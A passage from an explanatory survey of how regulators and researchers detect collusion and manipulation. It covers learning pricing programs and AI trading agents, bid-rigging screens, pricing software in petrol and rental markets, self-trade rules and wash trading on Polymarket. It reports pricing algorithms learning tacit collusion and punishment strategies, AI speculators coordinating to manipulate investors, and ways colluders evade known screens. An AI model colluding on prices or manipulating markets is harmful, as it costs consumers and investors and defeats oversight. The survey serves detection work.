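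Calvano and colleagues had claimed that there was very little scope for exploiting their programs, putting the average loss from not playing the best reply at 0.2%. This seems to conflict with the 17.5% figure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% measures only the gain from changing one decision and then returning to the old table. If so, both figures can be right. But the 17.5% comes mostly from pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%.

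Whether this counts as collusion depends on which rivals the threat must deter. No real seller knows its rival's complete table, so a threat that stops simple price cuts may be enough to keep prices high for years. But the forced cut by itself shows only that one seller's price depends on the other's, which is also true in many competitive markets. The classification also affects which remedy would work. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned tables as an implicit code of punishments and proposes to dismantle that code instead of targeting high prices directly. Dismantling it would do little to lower prices that don't depend on punishment.

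### Retraining one seller

If a program can learn to collude, it may also be able to learn to exploit a rival that colludes. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) bases a test on this idea. Two programs learn until their strategies settle. The tester then freezes one program, resets the other's exploration to 100%, and lets it learn again against the frozen rival. If the retrained program finds a more profitable strategy, the tester flags the pair for collusion.

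Courthoud first shows why a simpler test would fail. For a market this simple, Harrington had suggested prohibiting programs that base their prices on a rival's past prices. Courthoud's programs based their prices only on their own previous price, yet in 100 simulations their profits were closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When he forced one program to cut its price, the rival did not react because it could not detect the cut. The first program then lowered its price further for a few rounds before returning to the old level.

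This self-punishment is an accident of how the program learns. Late in training, a program rarely explores twice in a row. If it explores in 1% of rounds, the chance that it explores in both of two given consecutive rounds is 1 in 10,000. So it usually tries a price cut for only one round, then follows its table to an unprofitable price and assigns the cut a low value. It almost never tries staying at the first lower price, which would have been profitable.

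Retraining gives the program enough exploration to find this out. It earned more after retraining, both when the programs could see only their own prices and when they could also see each other's. Retraining brought no improvement when Courthoud tested a case without collusion, in which the rival always charged the competitive price. According to a summary of *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, the new strategies are usually but not always more competitive, so the tester should look for higher profit and not just a lower price.

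The competitive case is too easy to be a good test for false alarms. If the rival always charges the competitive price, no strategy can beat the competitive reply, so retraining can't improve a program that has already learned it. A harder test would be an honest program that has learned badly and could earn more by pricing differently. Retraining would probably improve that program too. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit seemingly collusive ones, which suggests that a gain from retraining can't distinguish collusion from error.

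The test could also miss the most effective collusion. The table shows the results expected under each explanation, assuming retraining finds any better strategy that exists.

| What keeps prices high | Rival's response to a forced cut | Result of retraining one seller |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment that makes every deviation unprofitable | Lowers its price | No gain |
| Punishment that deters only a brief cut | Lowers its price | Higher profit |
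| Self-punishment | None | Higher profit |
| Learning errors in programs without memory | None | Higher profit |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found almost no pairs of the first kind, so nearly all of their simulations contained something that retraining could detect, though there might be less to detect with more capable programs.

Retraining also isn't practical in a real market. The seller would lose money while its program experimented, and all its rivals would have to stop learning until it finished. Courthoud therefore proposes a version that needs only one firm's past data. Each time the program explored by trying a different price, it recorded what that price earned and which situation followed. The tester takes the most recent record for each combination of situation and price, computes the best strategy those records imply, and compares it with the program's current strategy.

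In simulations, the recomputed strategy was consistently more competitive when the programs had been colluding. Its profits seemed higher when each program saw only its own prices, though the results were very noisy, and they were not significantly higher when programs also saw their rival's prices. Courthoud suspects the recomputed strategy fits chance patterns in the data. The method found no better strategy against a rival that always charged the competitive price.

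The programs explore less as they settle, so many of the records will date from a time when the rival behaved differently. Using only the latest record for each case bases the estimate on a single observation. The regret audit avoids this problem by requiring continued randomisation, but it needs very long logs. Courthoud's paper is preliminary and reports its results in charts without error rates, so nobody can yet work out how often a flag from his test would be right.

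### Traders who see only the market price

Sellers in these simulations usually see each other's prices, but traders in a financial market may see only a market price that many other orders also affect. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies learning programs that trade on private information in such a market. If one of them buys heavily on information that an asset is underpriced, it pushes up the price and leaves less profit for the others. The informed traders earn more as a group if they all trade less heavily.

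Dou and colleagues distinguish two ways the programs can end up doing this. One uses the price as a trigger. The programs trade cautiously while the price stays within its usual range, and trade aggressively for a while after it moves too far. Unrelated orders can also move the price, so this punishment may begin even if no program has stopped trading cautiously.

The other is a learning bias that the programs share. Suppose a program trades aggressively a few times and loses money through bad luck. It gives aggressive trading a low score and stops trying it, so it never corrects the score. After a lucky result, the program keeps repeating the action until its luck averages out, which corrects the score. The uncorrected errors therefore make the program more cautious, and they can do the same to every program that learns in the same way.

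A forced deviation would reveal the price trigger but not the shared bias. If the tester made one program trade aggressively, the others would carry on as before, since they hold back because of their own past losses, not because of what a rival might do. The lack of retaliation would look like competition even though profits were supra-competitive. Retraining or a regret audit is more likely to detect the bias because both look for profit that the program has failed to take. Neither would show which of the two mechanisms was at work.

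According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), Goldstein and Dou's newer research shows how informed AI speculators could cause a different kind of harm by coordinating to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These investors buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, which amplifies price movements that others start. A test for traders who hold back might miss this manipulation, because the speculators could profit by moving the price.

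### What carries over to real markets

In a simulation, a researcher knows the competitive price and every program's full strategy, and can rerun the same market with one thing changed. No competition authority has all of these advantages when it investigates a real market. Even with them, researchers still disagree about whether two Q-learning programs collude. Better access to real pricing software would settle many questions of fact, but not whether a price war counts as punishment if a cleverer rival could profit from provoking it.

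Another obstacle is how long the programs take to learn. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about a year and seven months at one price change a minute, or 97 years at one an hour. Prices began to rise well before then, though, and firms could train their programs in advance. The objection is also weaker for Fish and colleagues' language-model agents, which were quicker. But Q-learning simulations don't show what software firms actually run, and competitors may well use different kinds.

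Training in advance may not help the programs collude, since what they learn seems to be specific to the partner they learned with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately and turned learning off, a price-based counterpart of the profit-gain index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues left learning on in a similar test and saw the profit-gain index drop from 0.85 to about 0.20, then climb again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. If deployed programs behaved the same way, prices should fall when one seller replaces its software and recover some time later. An investigator could look for this pattern in market data without access to either program.

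## Market records: cartel screens and studies of pricing software

Economists designed most screens for market data to detect human cartels. Authorities have convicted some of those cartels, so researchers can check whether a screen would have flagged them. Harrington (2004) surveyed the methods in *Detecting Cartels* and judged that economic analysis had played almost no part in discovering real cartels. That has begun to change. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) lists Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland, Britain and the United States among the countries whose agencies are adopting screens for bids on public contracts.

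### Bids that are too alike

When a cartel rigs a tender (an invitation to bid for a contract, which usually goes to the lowest bidder), its members decide beforehand who will win. The others submit cover bids. These only have to lose, so they needn't reflect each firm's own costs, and they may end up close together.

The variance screen tests for this using the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. Suppose four firms bid 100, 101, 102 and 103. The mean is 101.5 and the standard deviation about 1.3, so the coefficient is about 1.3%. If the bids are 90, 100, 108 and 118, it is about 11%. An investigator would look more closely at firms whose bids are repeatedly clustered like the first set.

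Honest firms may also bid alike if they buy materials from the same supplier and work from the same published cost estimate. A careful cartel can avoid the pattern by raising every bid by the same percentage. If the four firms in the second tender each add 10% to the bid they would have made in competition, the mean and the standard deviation both rise by 10% and the coefficient stays at 11%. Harrington points out that the same method defeats more elaborate tests of how rivals' bids are related.

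Some screens treat the winning bid separately. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of Swiss railway procurement, also uses the standard deviation of the losing bids alone. An investigator can divide the gap between the two lowest bids by this standard deviation. With bids of 100, 105, 106 and 107, the gap is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the ratio is 5. For the bids of 90, 100, 108 and 118, the ratio is only about 1.1. A high ratio suggests that the losing bidders kept their bids well above the winner's.

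### A sudden change in pricing

An investigator can also compare a market with its own past. When a cartel forms or collapses, its members should change how they set prices, which may produce a *structural break*, a date at which the relation between prices and costs or demand changes. The standard Chow test fits one equation to the whole period, then separate equations to the periods before and after the date. If splitting the data improves the fit by more than chance would explain, there is a break.

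The investigator needs to choose the date using evidence other than the prices. Anyone who picks the week when prices jump and then tests the same prices will find breaks that aren't there. Harrington suggests using events that could help a cartel form, such as the founding of a trade association. Members of the lysine cartel founded one, and Oklahoma's highway department began receiving identical bids only some time after asphalt refiners formed theirs.

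These events can also change prices for innocent reasons. A trade association may spread information that makes its members' prices move together, and the exit of a competitor raises prices even if the remaining firms compete. The end of a cartel may be easier to recognise. For example, growing competition from Chinese manufacturers eventually broke up the vitamin C cartel. New competition lowers prices in any market, but Harrington would expect an abrupt change in how firms price only if a cartel had collapsed.

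### Too few close losing bids

When all the bids in a sealed-bid auction become public, an investigator can see what would have happened if a firm had bid differently. For example, a firm that won with 100 when its lowest rival bid 103 would also have won with 102. An investigator using the regret audit can work this out for a shop's prices only if the pricing program randomises.

In a 2022 *Econometrica* paper, Chassang and colleagues studied about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese municipalities between 2004 and 2018, and about 78,000 national construction auctions held between 2001 and 2006. For each bid, they calculated the gap between it and the lowest rival bid as a share of the reserve price (the most the buyer will pay). Very few bids won or lost by a tiny margin.

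This is odd because an isolated winner could have charged more. Let *D*(*b*) be a firm's chance of winning with a bid of *b*, and *c* its cost. If the firm competes, no higher bid *b*′ can offer a larger expected profit:

(*b* − *c*) · *D*(*b*) ≥ (*b*′ − *c*) · *D*(*b*′)

Costs can't be negative, and a higher bid never improves the chance of winning, so *b* · *D*(*b*) ≥ *b*′ · *D*(*b*′). A firm that wins 20% of its auctions should therefore win at most 19.8% if it raises every bid by 1%. If the records show that it would still have won 20%, at least some of its bids were not competitive, whatever its costs and whatever it knew about its rivals.

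Strictly, *D* is what the firm believed when it bid. Over many auctions, those beliefs should match the results on average, as long as the firm learns the results and the investigator selects auctions using only what the firm knew beforehand. Using only the auctions the firm won would bias the test, because the firm couldn't have known it would win them.

A less visible anomaly in both sets of auctions was that a bid 2% lower would have more than quadrupled the average chance of winning. In the city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion, it would have raised the chance from 22.6% to 66.2%. On those averages, a firm that bid 100 would have had a higher expected profit by bidding 98, unless its cost was above about 97.

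High costs could explain why firms didn't bid lower, but they make it harder to explain why firms didn't bid higher. In Tsuchiura, bids 0.08% higher would have won about as often, and a firm with a thin margin loses little if a higher bid fails. Using this increase alone, the researchers concluded with 95% confidence that at least 13% of the bids were not competitive. Adding the 2% cut, and assuming that bids exceeded costs by at least 2.5%, raised the figure to 60%.

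They also tested the 30 most active firms in each set separately and found some non-competitive bidding by 18 of the municipal bidders and 24 of the national ones. At 95% confidence, chance alone should produce one or two such results among 30 competitive firms.

Known cartels provide a way to check this screen. Japan's competition authority investigated four bidding rings that appear in the national data, and in three of them the gap around the winning bid disappeared once the investigation began. The exception was a group of concrete suppliers who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

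Chassang and colleagues consider several innocent explanations for the gap. Rounding would leave gaps at every price level, but the gap was much smaller among low bids. Random mistakes would fill the gap. A firm short of capacity has a higher effective cost, which gives it more reason to raise its bid. Still, a firm that is consistently wrong about its rivals can fail the test without colluding.

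### Firms that know about the screen

A related test compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Under competition, which of two nearly equal bidders wins is close to random, so the two groups should have had about the same amount of work recently. If a cartel takes turns, the narrow winner will tend to be the firm that has had less. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto's *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions* applied this test, previously used in Japan, to auctions in Indonesia, Georgia, Mongolia, Malta and California. In Indonesia, narrow winners had significantly less recent work, which implied that at least about 3% of all auctions were not competitive. Because the test is based on a theory of bidding, it didn't have to be trained on convicted Indonesian cartels.

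Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, studied how firms respond when told they have failed a screen. They selected 240 Japanese construction firms with suspicious bids, and in February 2019 sent 106 of them a letter explaining the test and the firm's own result. The contracts went to the bidder with the best ratio of quality to price. The test checked whether bidders who narrowly lost on this ratio had asked systematically higher prices than the winner, which shouldn't happen under competition.

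After the letters, the firms that received one passed the test as a group. Their test statistic fell from 8.25 to 1.56, while the other firms' fell only from 5.80 to 5.66. A value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, prices did not fall. Losing bidders in the first group more often bid above the secret reserve price, so their bids could not win. Narrow winners and narrow losers still differed in the comparison of recent work. Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms probably kept colluding and hid the evidence. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and some of these changes are significant only at the 10% level, but it is hard to see why firms that had started to compete would submit more bids that could not win.

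Chassang and colleagues argue that screens that every competitive firm can pass always leave a cartel worse off, even if the cartel adapts. Even if they are right, such screens may not help the buyer much. The letters carried no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what firms would do if failing a screen led to a raid. It does suggest that an authority should be careful about publishing the details of its tests.

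### Screens trained on past cases

A researcher can calculate many screens for each tender and train a program to recognise which combinations indicate a cartel, rather than choosing one statistic and a cut-off. The training requires tenders already labelled as collusive or competitive. Huber and Imhof did this in 2019 with the lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors, and with an average of the predictions from several other methods, including neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees).

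Their method assumed that every bidder in a rigged tender belonged to the cartel. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, point out that bids from honest outsiders obscure the pattern. Suppose the four firms that bid 100 to 103 face two outsiders, who bid 92 and 115. The coefficient of variation rises from 1.3% to about 7%, although the cartel hasn't changed its behaviour. Wallimann and colleagues therefore use a larger set of screens.

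Another solution is to test groups of bidders instead of whole tenders. In the example, the six firms form 15 possible groups of four, one of which still has a coefficient of 1.3%. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, applied this to Swiss, Japanese and Italian data. Four machine-learning methods correctly classified 90% of the collusive and competitive groups.

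But the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of firms. Twenty firms form 4,845 possible groups of four, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent groups would produce over 200 false alarms if all the firms were honest. An investigator would probably do better to test only groups of firms that often bid in the same tenders.

A screen trained in one country may also fail in another, because auction rules affect what a cartel needs to do. The lowest bid won in the Swiss and Japanese auctions. Some of the Italian auctions used an average of the bids to choose the winner, so a cartel could gain by submitting bids that shifted the average. Imhof and Wallimann found that the variance and uniformity of a group's bids were the most useful predictors in every setting. It is therefore reasonable to calculate the same statistics in a new country, but a cut-off learned from Swiss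 road builders may not work there, and the authority may have no convicted cartels to test it on.

### German petrol stations

Studies of pricing software have even less information to work with, since researchers usually don't know which firms use it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe how they worked around this with Assad and Xu in Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices to a public database. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017.

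The researchers looked for structural breaks in four measures for each station: how often it changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They found the week with the clearest break in each measure, and classed the station as having adopted the software if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition.

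Some of those matches could be coincidences. Four weeks picked at random from a two-year period would include at least two within four weeks of each other nearly 40% of the time. The better evidence is that most breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't. A station that expects more customers might both buy the software and raise its margin. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters often help pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. This estimate would be unreliable if a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way while promoting the software.

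Software could raise margins without weakening competition if it is better at working out what customers will pay. But a station with no local competitor should benefit from that too, and the study found no increase in margins for such stations. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all of them had adopted the software, by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. If the usual margin were 8 cents a litre, drivers would be paying about 3 cents more per litre.

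Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This pattern resembles the punishments in the Q-learning simulations, though any competitive seller may match a price cut. The researchers know of no direct evidence that a petrol brand or software company acted anticompetitively. They also could not see whether competing stations had bought the same software.

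### Online shops and rented flats

There is much less to report about online retail. Clark and Ershov cite work by Brown and MacKay that found algorithmic pricing among online sellers of pharmaceutical drugs. They also stress that, in theory, different combinations of algorithms can strengthen or weaken competition, so the German result can't be assumed to hold for online retail.

The evidence is mixed for rented flats, the market at issue in the RealPage litigation. A 2023 working paper by Calder-Wang and Kim, cited in Harrington's *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (2024), found that buildings with pricing software raised rents more in booms than other buildings in the same market and lowered them in busts, as one would expect if their managers had become better at following demand. But it also found that where more buildings used the software, rents could be higher both for those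 buildings and for their competitors. Better pricing by each landlord separately doesn't obviously explain this.

### Did firms coordinate their decision to buy?

Harrington asks whether competitors who use the same supplier's pricing software agreed to adopt it. A firm may have good reason to buy the software even if no competitor does, so the purchase alone is little evidence of an agreement. He argues that the supplier would design the software differently if the firms had agreed than if each had adopted it independently, and that prices reveal which design the supplier chose.

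The earlier market in which a seller's sales are 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rivals' price, can illustrate this. Assume now that there are many sellers, that only the average of rivals' prices matters, and that demand fluctuates around this level. Software can follow the fluctuations, while a seller without it has to charge one price throughout. Production still costs nothing. Harrington's formulas then give these prices:

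| Share of sellers using the software | Users' average price if they coordinated | Other sellers' price in that case | Everyone's average price if each decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.29 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 4.68 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| 75% | 5.22 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| 100% | 6.00 | – | 4.00 |

If the sellers coordinate, the supplier acts as their cartel's manager. The more sellers belong to the cartel, the fewer outsiders can undercut it and the higher the price it can charge.

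When sellers decide independently whether to buy the software, the supplier has reason to keep the average price at 4, because a seller will pay only for the difference between what it earns with the software and what it would earn without it. If all the other sellers use software that charges 6 on average, a seller that doesn't buy it can charge 4.50 and earn 40.50, while each user earns 36 plus whatever it gains from following demand. High prices therefore make the software less attractive to buy. If the average stays at 4, sellers with and without the software both earn 32 before that gain, so the supplier can charge for the whole gain.

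The software changes prices even when sellers adopt it independently. If every seller uses it and demand rises from 12 to 15, the price rises from 4 to 5.50, compared with 5 if the sellers had written their own programs. When demand falls, the software cuts the price further than their own programs would. In this model, sharp price rises in a boom happen with or without an agreement, so an investigator shouldn't treat them as a sign of one.

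Harrington prefers to test whether users' average price rises with the share of firms that have adopted the pricing software. Non-users' prices may respond too slowly to be reliable evidence, and comparing users with non-users can mislead if their costs differ. An authority running his preferred test needs to know who adopted, what they charged and what else influenced prices. Adoption also has to vary between places or over time. If high-cost firms adopt first, the average price may fall as others join, which could hide an agreement. Conversely, if landlords buy software in districts where demand is growing, rents and adoption will rise together even without an agreement.

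A more basic difficulty is that researchers interpret the German results differently. Users of the software charged more when more of their competitors were users. Harrington takes this as support for the pattern he predicts under coordinated adoption, while Clark and Ershov interpret it as a sign of tacit collusion that developed after the stations had bought the software. In Harrington's model, the software follows a fixed rule and can't learn to punish a rival's price cut. If real software can, prices may rise with adoption even though every firm bought it independently, and the test would wrongly indicate an agreement. Harrington wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet documented such learned collusion in a real market. If somebody does, his test will be less useful as evidence of an agreement.

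### What carries over to AI agents

Break screens and the petrol study need a stable benchmark, usually a period when firms set prices in some other way. Markets with AI agents may not have one. An operator can replace the underlying model or rewrite the instructions at any time, and either change could cause a break that has nothing to do with rivals. If agents have set prices in a market from the start, there is no earlier period to compare it with.

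Most screens also need many comparable decisions. Investigators can compare bids for a bridge and a road by measuring each against a reserve price or an engineer's estimate. Agents that quote prices or bid for contracts produce comparable records, but tasks unsuited to the regret audit, such as reviewing software, usually don't. Low variance among an agent's software approvals, for example, would have no obvious meaning.

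Trained screens also need labelled cases, and there is no collection of convicted AI cartels. Researchers could create examples by telling agents to collude in an experiment, but a screen trained on those examples would learn to recognise instructed collusion, which may look different from collusion that arises when agents reach high prices without being told to.

The missing-bids test has the best chance of working unchanged. It needs neither past convictions nor an earlier competitive period, and it allows costs to differ in every auction. It does require that winning one contract doesn't affect the cost of the next, and that bidders see the results and learn from them. A newly deployed agent may fail the test because it hasn't yet learned how its rivals bid, so an investigator should give more weight to a failure that persists after the agent has seen plenty of results.

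## Trading records: self-trades, wash trades and linked accounts

Unlike a price or a bid, a trading record shows both sides of a deal, so an investigator can ask whether the buyer and seller were really the same party. This is easy to check if the exchange knows who owns every account, and American rules show what a regulator can then do without proving intent. Where anyone can open thousands of anonymous accounts, the investigator has to infer common control from how they trade.

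### One firm on both sides of a trade

A large trading firm may run dozens of programs. One buys a company's shares because they look cheap, while another sells the same shares to reduce the risk of a different holding. If an exchange matches the two orders, the firm has traded with itself. The shares still have the same *beneficial owner* (the party that gains or loses when the price moves), but the trade adds to the publicly reported volume. Other investors may take high volume as a sign of interest in the shares.

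American law already prohibited self-trades made to create a false appearance of activity. That offence depends on purpose, and a firm whose programs traded with each other by accident can truthfully deny having that purpose. *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes cases in which accidental self-trades made up more than 5% of a day's volume in a security, as found by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA also expected that firms would let the trades continue because preventing them costs money.

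FINRA's Rule 5210, *Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, forbids a firm to report a trade that it doesn't believe is genuine. Under Supplementary Material .02, in force since August 2014, unintentional self-trades generally count as genuine, but a firm must have reasonable procedures to review its trading and prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or trading desk, or from related ones. Trades between unrelated algorithms in the same firm generally count as genuine too.

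The rule presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the same "most discrete unit" of the firm's internal controls, roughly the smallest group with its own supervision. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) explains that algorithms in such a unit can usually communicate with each other or answer to the same people. A firm can rebut the presumption by showing that effective information barriers separate the algorithms, that different people supervise them, or that they operate independently in some other way.

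An industry group objected that firms define these units for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the strategies inside them are related. That is probably true, but the firm has the records that would show whether they are. Without the presumption, a regulator would have to use the programs themselves to show that the strategies are related, and their code may reveal little.

### How the rule changed before approval

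FINRA's first version, from August 2013, was stricter. It called the trades "wash sales", treated them as generally not genuine, and required procedures to prevent them. It already made an exception for unrelated algorithms, provided nobody was using them to manipulate the market.

Trade associations replied that the name implied fraud. One also warned that firms would have to share order information between their programs, which would take substantial development work, and that firms currently checked for wash sales only after trading. An anonymous commenter thought the proposal too weak and argued that FINRA should prohibit regular self-trades, even between separate algorithms, because they are a predictable result of how firms choose to trade.

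FINRA mostly moved towards the industry's position. Its December 2013 amendment renamed the trades "self-trades", classed them as genuine, and required firms only to prevent a pattern or practice of them. The SEC approved the amended rule in May 2014 (*Order Approving Proposed Rule Change, as Modified by Amendment No. 1*).

FINRA rejected a request to limit its rule to self-trades that make up a material share of a security's volume. A firm often can't know that share while it is trading. FINRA also refused to set a threshold below which self-trading would be unlimited. This leaves firms unsure how much self-trading is allowed, but a published limit would have told them how much they could do without consequence. Japanese construction firms stopped failing a bidding test after learning how it worked, which suggests that this risk is real.

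FINRA warned that frequent trades between a firm's supposedly unrelated algorithms may raise a presumption that the firm intended those trades. A futures industry group replied that volume alone can't show intent. The group has a point, because two busy programs will often trade with each other by chance. If one accounts for 20% of all buying in a security and the other for 20% of all selling, and orders meet at random, about 4% of the volume will be self-trades. An investigator should therefore compare the number of self-trades with the number expected by chance.

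### Prevention at the exchange and rules based on effect

Exchanges can prevent many self-trades. With *self-match prevention*, a firm attaches the same identifier to orders that shouldn't trade with each other. If two of them are about to match, the exchange cancels the older order, the newer one or both, depending on the setting. FINRA pointed to such tools when it kept the duty to "prevent" self-trades.

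The protection depends on the identifiers. A firm that gives two desks different identifiers can still trade with itself, and the tool can't block trades between accounts whose common owner is hidden. The prediction market Polymarket has blocked trades between an account and itself since April 2023. This prevents accidental self-trades, but anyone who wants to trade with themselves can open a second account.

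European Union law goes further in defining manipulation by a trade's effect. Under the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, manipulation includes any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, or that fixes the price at an artificial level. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead, although a trader can defend itself by showing both legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. The regulation's indicators of manipulation include trades that don't change the beneficial owner.

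This suits algorithms because an authority doesn't have to decide what a program intended. The authority still has to identify the person or firm responsible, whom the American self-trade rule assumes is already known.

### Accounts without owners

Polymarket users had both a way to wash trade and a reason to do it. They trade shares in the answers to questions such as who will win an election. A Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens, and a No share pays one dollar if it doesn't. Someone who buys one of each through two accounts takes no risk, because the pair always pays one dollar. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* that the platform did not verify identities or charge transaction fees, and that users hoped for an *airdrop*, a free distribution of new tokens that might reward past activity.

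Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can see which accounts traded with each other. The simplest test is to look for an account that trades with itself or a pair that quickly reverses a trade. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, applied such a rule to 600 Polymarket markets over 28 days, flagging a trade if the same account was on both sides or if the two accounts swapped roles within 128 blocks (about four minutes). The rule flagged 0.97% of trades in the median market and 22.2% in the market with the highest share.

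This is a lower bound, as Dubach emphasises, because small changes are enough to evade the rule. Sirolly and colleagues describe three accounts that passed 63,000 shares among themselves. The first two opened opposite positions by trading with each other. The second sold its shares to the third, which then closed its position by trading with the first. All three had closed their positions within two minutes. Each pair of accounts traded only once, so a search for reversed pairs would find nothing.

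A search for closed cycles can find three accounts trading in a triangle. Victor and Weintraud's *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly trade in circles, then subtracts each account's sales from its purchases within the group. If the result is close to zero for every account, the method flags the trades. It doesn't require exactly zero because wash traders may deliberately buy and sell slightly different amounts.

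Real schemes don't always form closed cycles, however. In a Polymarket market on the 2024 election result in Pennsylvania, accounts named MAY175 and MAY176 traded the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, generating about 656,000 shares of volume. Then an outsider's order interrupted the trades and left both accounts with shares they had to sell. Other groups pass shares along a chain. One chain of 985 trades among 16 accounts began with a purchase from an outsider and ended with a sale to outsiders. When Sirolly and colleagues ran Victor and Weintraud's method on Polymarket, it missed much of the volume from suspected wash trades that did not form cycles.

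### Scoring accounts by the company they keep

The method of Sirolly and colleagues relies on wash traders closing their positions so that they can reuse the money, and trading mostly with other accounts that do the same. It does not require the trades to form a cycle.

An account counts as having closed a position when its holding falls to 0.5% or less of its previous peak. The account's starting score is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. If it traded 900 shares in such markets and 100 in a market where it held its shares to the end, it starts at 0.9. The method then repeatedly updates every account's score to the average of its own starting score and the scores of its counterparties:

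*x*ᵢ = ½ · (*x*ᵢ⁰ + Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ · *x*ⱼ), or for all accounts together, *x* = ½(*x*⁰ + *Bx*)

Here *x*ᵢ⁰ is the starting score of account *i*, *b*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of account *i*'s volume traded with account *j*, and *B* is the table of these fractions. The scores always settle at a unique solution.

Suppose two accounts trade only with each other and both start with a score of 0.9. Each update gives ½ · (0.9 + 0.9), so they stay at 0.9. A third account also starts at 0.9 but trades with accounts whose scores have settled at 0.1, so its score falls to ½ · (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.5. A method based only on how often accounts closed their positions would have scored all three the same.

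The method flags a trade if the scores of both accounts reach a threshold, which can differ between markets. For each threshold from 0.8 to 0.99, it calculates the *spillover*, the share of the suspected accounts' volume traded with anyone outside the suspected group. If these accounts trade 950 shares among themselves and 50 with others, the spillover is 5%. The method picks the threshold with the lowest spillover. If that spillover is above 10%, the method flags nothing in that market.

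In the Pennsylvania market, nearly a third of the 453 accounts started with a score of at least 0.9. After three updates, only about 14% still scored that high, and just five of those had traded with another account that did. Three of the five were MAY175, MAY176 and a partner, MAY20. Together, these three produced more than half of the market's share volume.

Weighting the starting score by volume makes some disguises less effective. An account called Mazric made small, apparently genuine trades in several markets, but most of its volume came from large trades with partner accounts. In one market, Mazric and a partner held opposite positions of 33,970 shares until the result was known. One account's large profit equalled the other's loss, so together they had risked nothing.

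The method also misses some schemes. An account called monasa started with 15,169 shares, worth about $30 in total at its selling price. It sold about 12,000 of them to three partner accounts, bought them back, and repeated this 280 times with new partners. This generated 6.7 million shares of volume, but the method did not flag monasa's trades at the researchers' preferred settings.

A group that knew the settings could also escape detection by adding a few real trades with outsiders to exceed the 10% spillover limit, though it might lose money on them. If every member does a fraction *s* of its trading in a market with outsiders, the spillover is 2*s*/(1 + *s*), which passes 10% once *s* is slightly above 5%.

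### Why the estimates are so far apart

Sirolly and colleagues classify nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume from November 2022 to October 2025 as likely wash trading. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of prices in markets on geopolitical events, used the same method to clean its data and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. Dubach compares his figures with the range of 25 to 70% that Cong and colleagues reported in 2023 for unregulated crypto exchanges.

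| Test | Where the researchers applied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same account on both sides, or a quick reversal (Dubach) | 600 Polymarket markets, 28 days in 2026 | Median 0.97% of trades, maximum 22.2% |
| Network scoring (Fan and colleagues) | Polymarket markets in a study of geopolitical events, 2022–2026 | 13.8% of shares |
| Network scoring (Sirolly and colleagues) | All Polymarket markets, 2022–2025 | Nearly 25% of volume |
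| Earlier estimates, as cited by Dubach | Unregulated token exchanges | 25–70% of volume |

This doesn't mean that wash trading on Polymarket fell from 25% to 1%. The strict rule can't detect triangles, chains or large clusters. A median also gives every market the same weight. If nine markets each traded 100 shares, with 1% in wash trades, and a tenth traded 900, with half in wash trades, the median would be 1%, but wash trades would make up about 25% of the total volume.

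The samples differ as well. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 45% of the volume in sports markets but only 3% in crypto markets, which made up 58% of Dubach's sample. Timing matters just as much, because the weekly estimate from network scoring reached almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back at about 20% in early October. Fan and colleagues included trades up to September 2026. They calculated the scores only from their chosen markets, so an account's behaviour in other markets did not affect its score.

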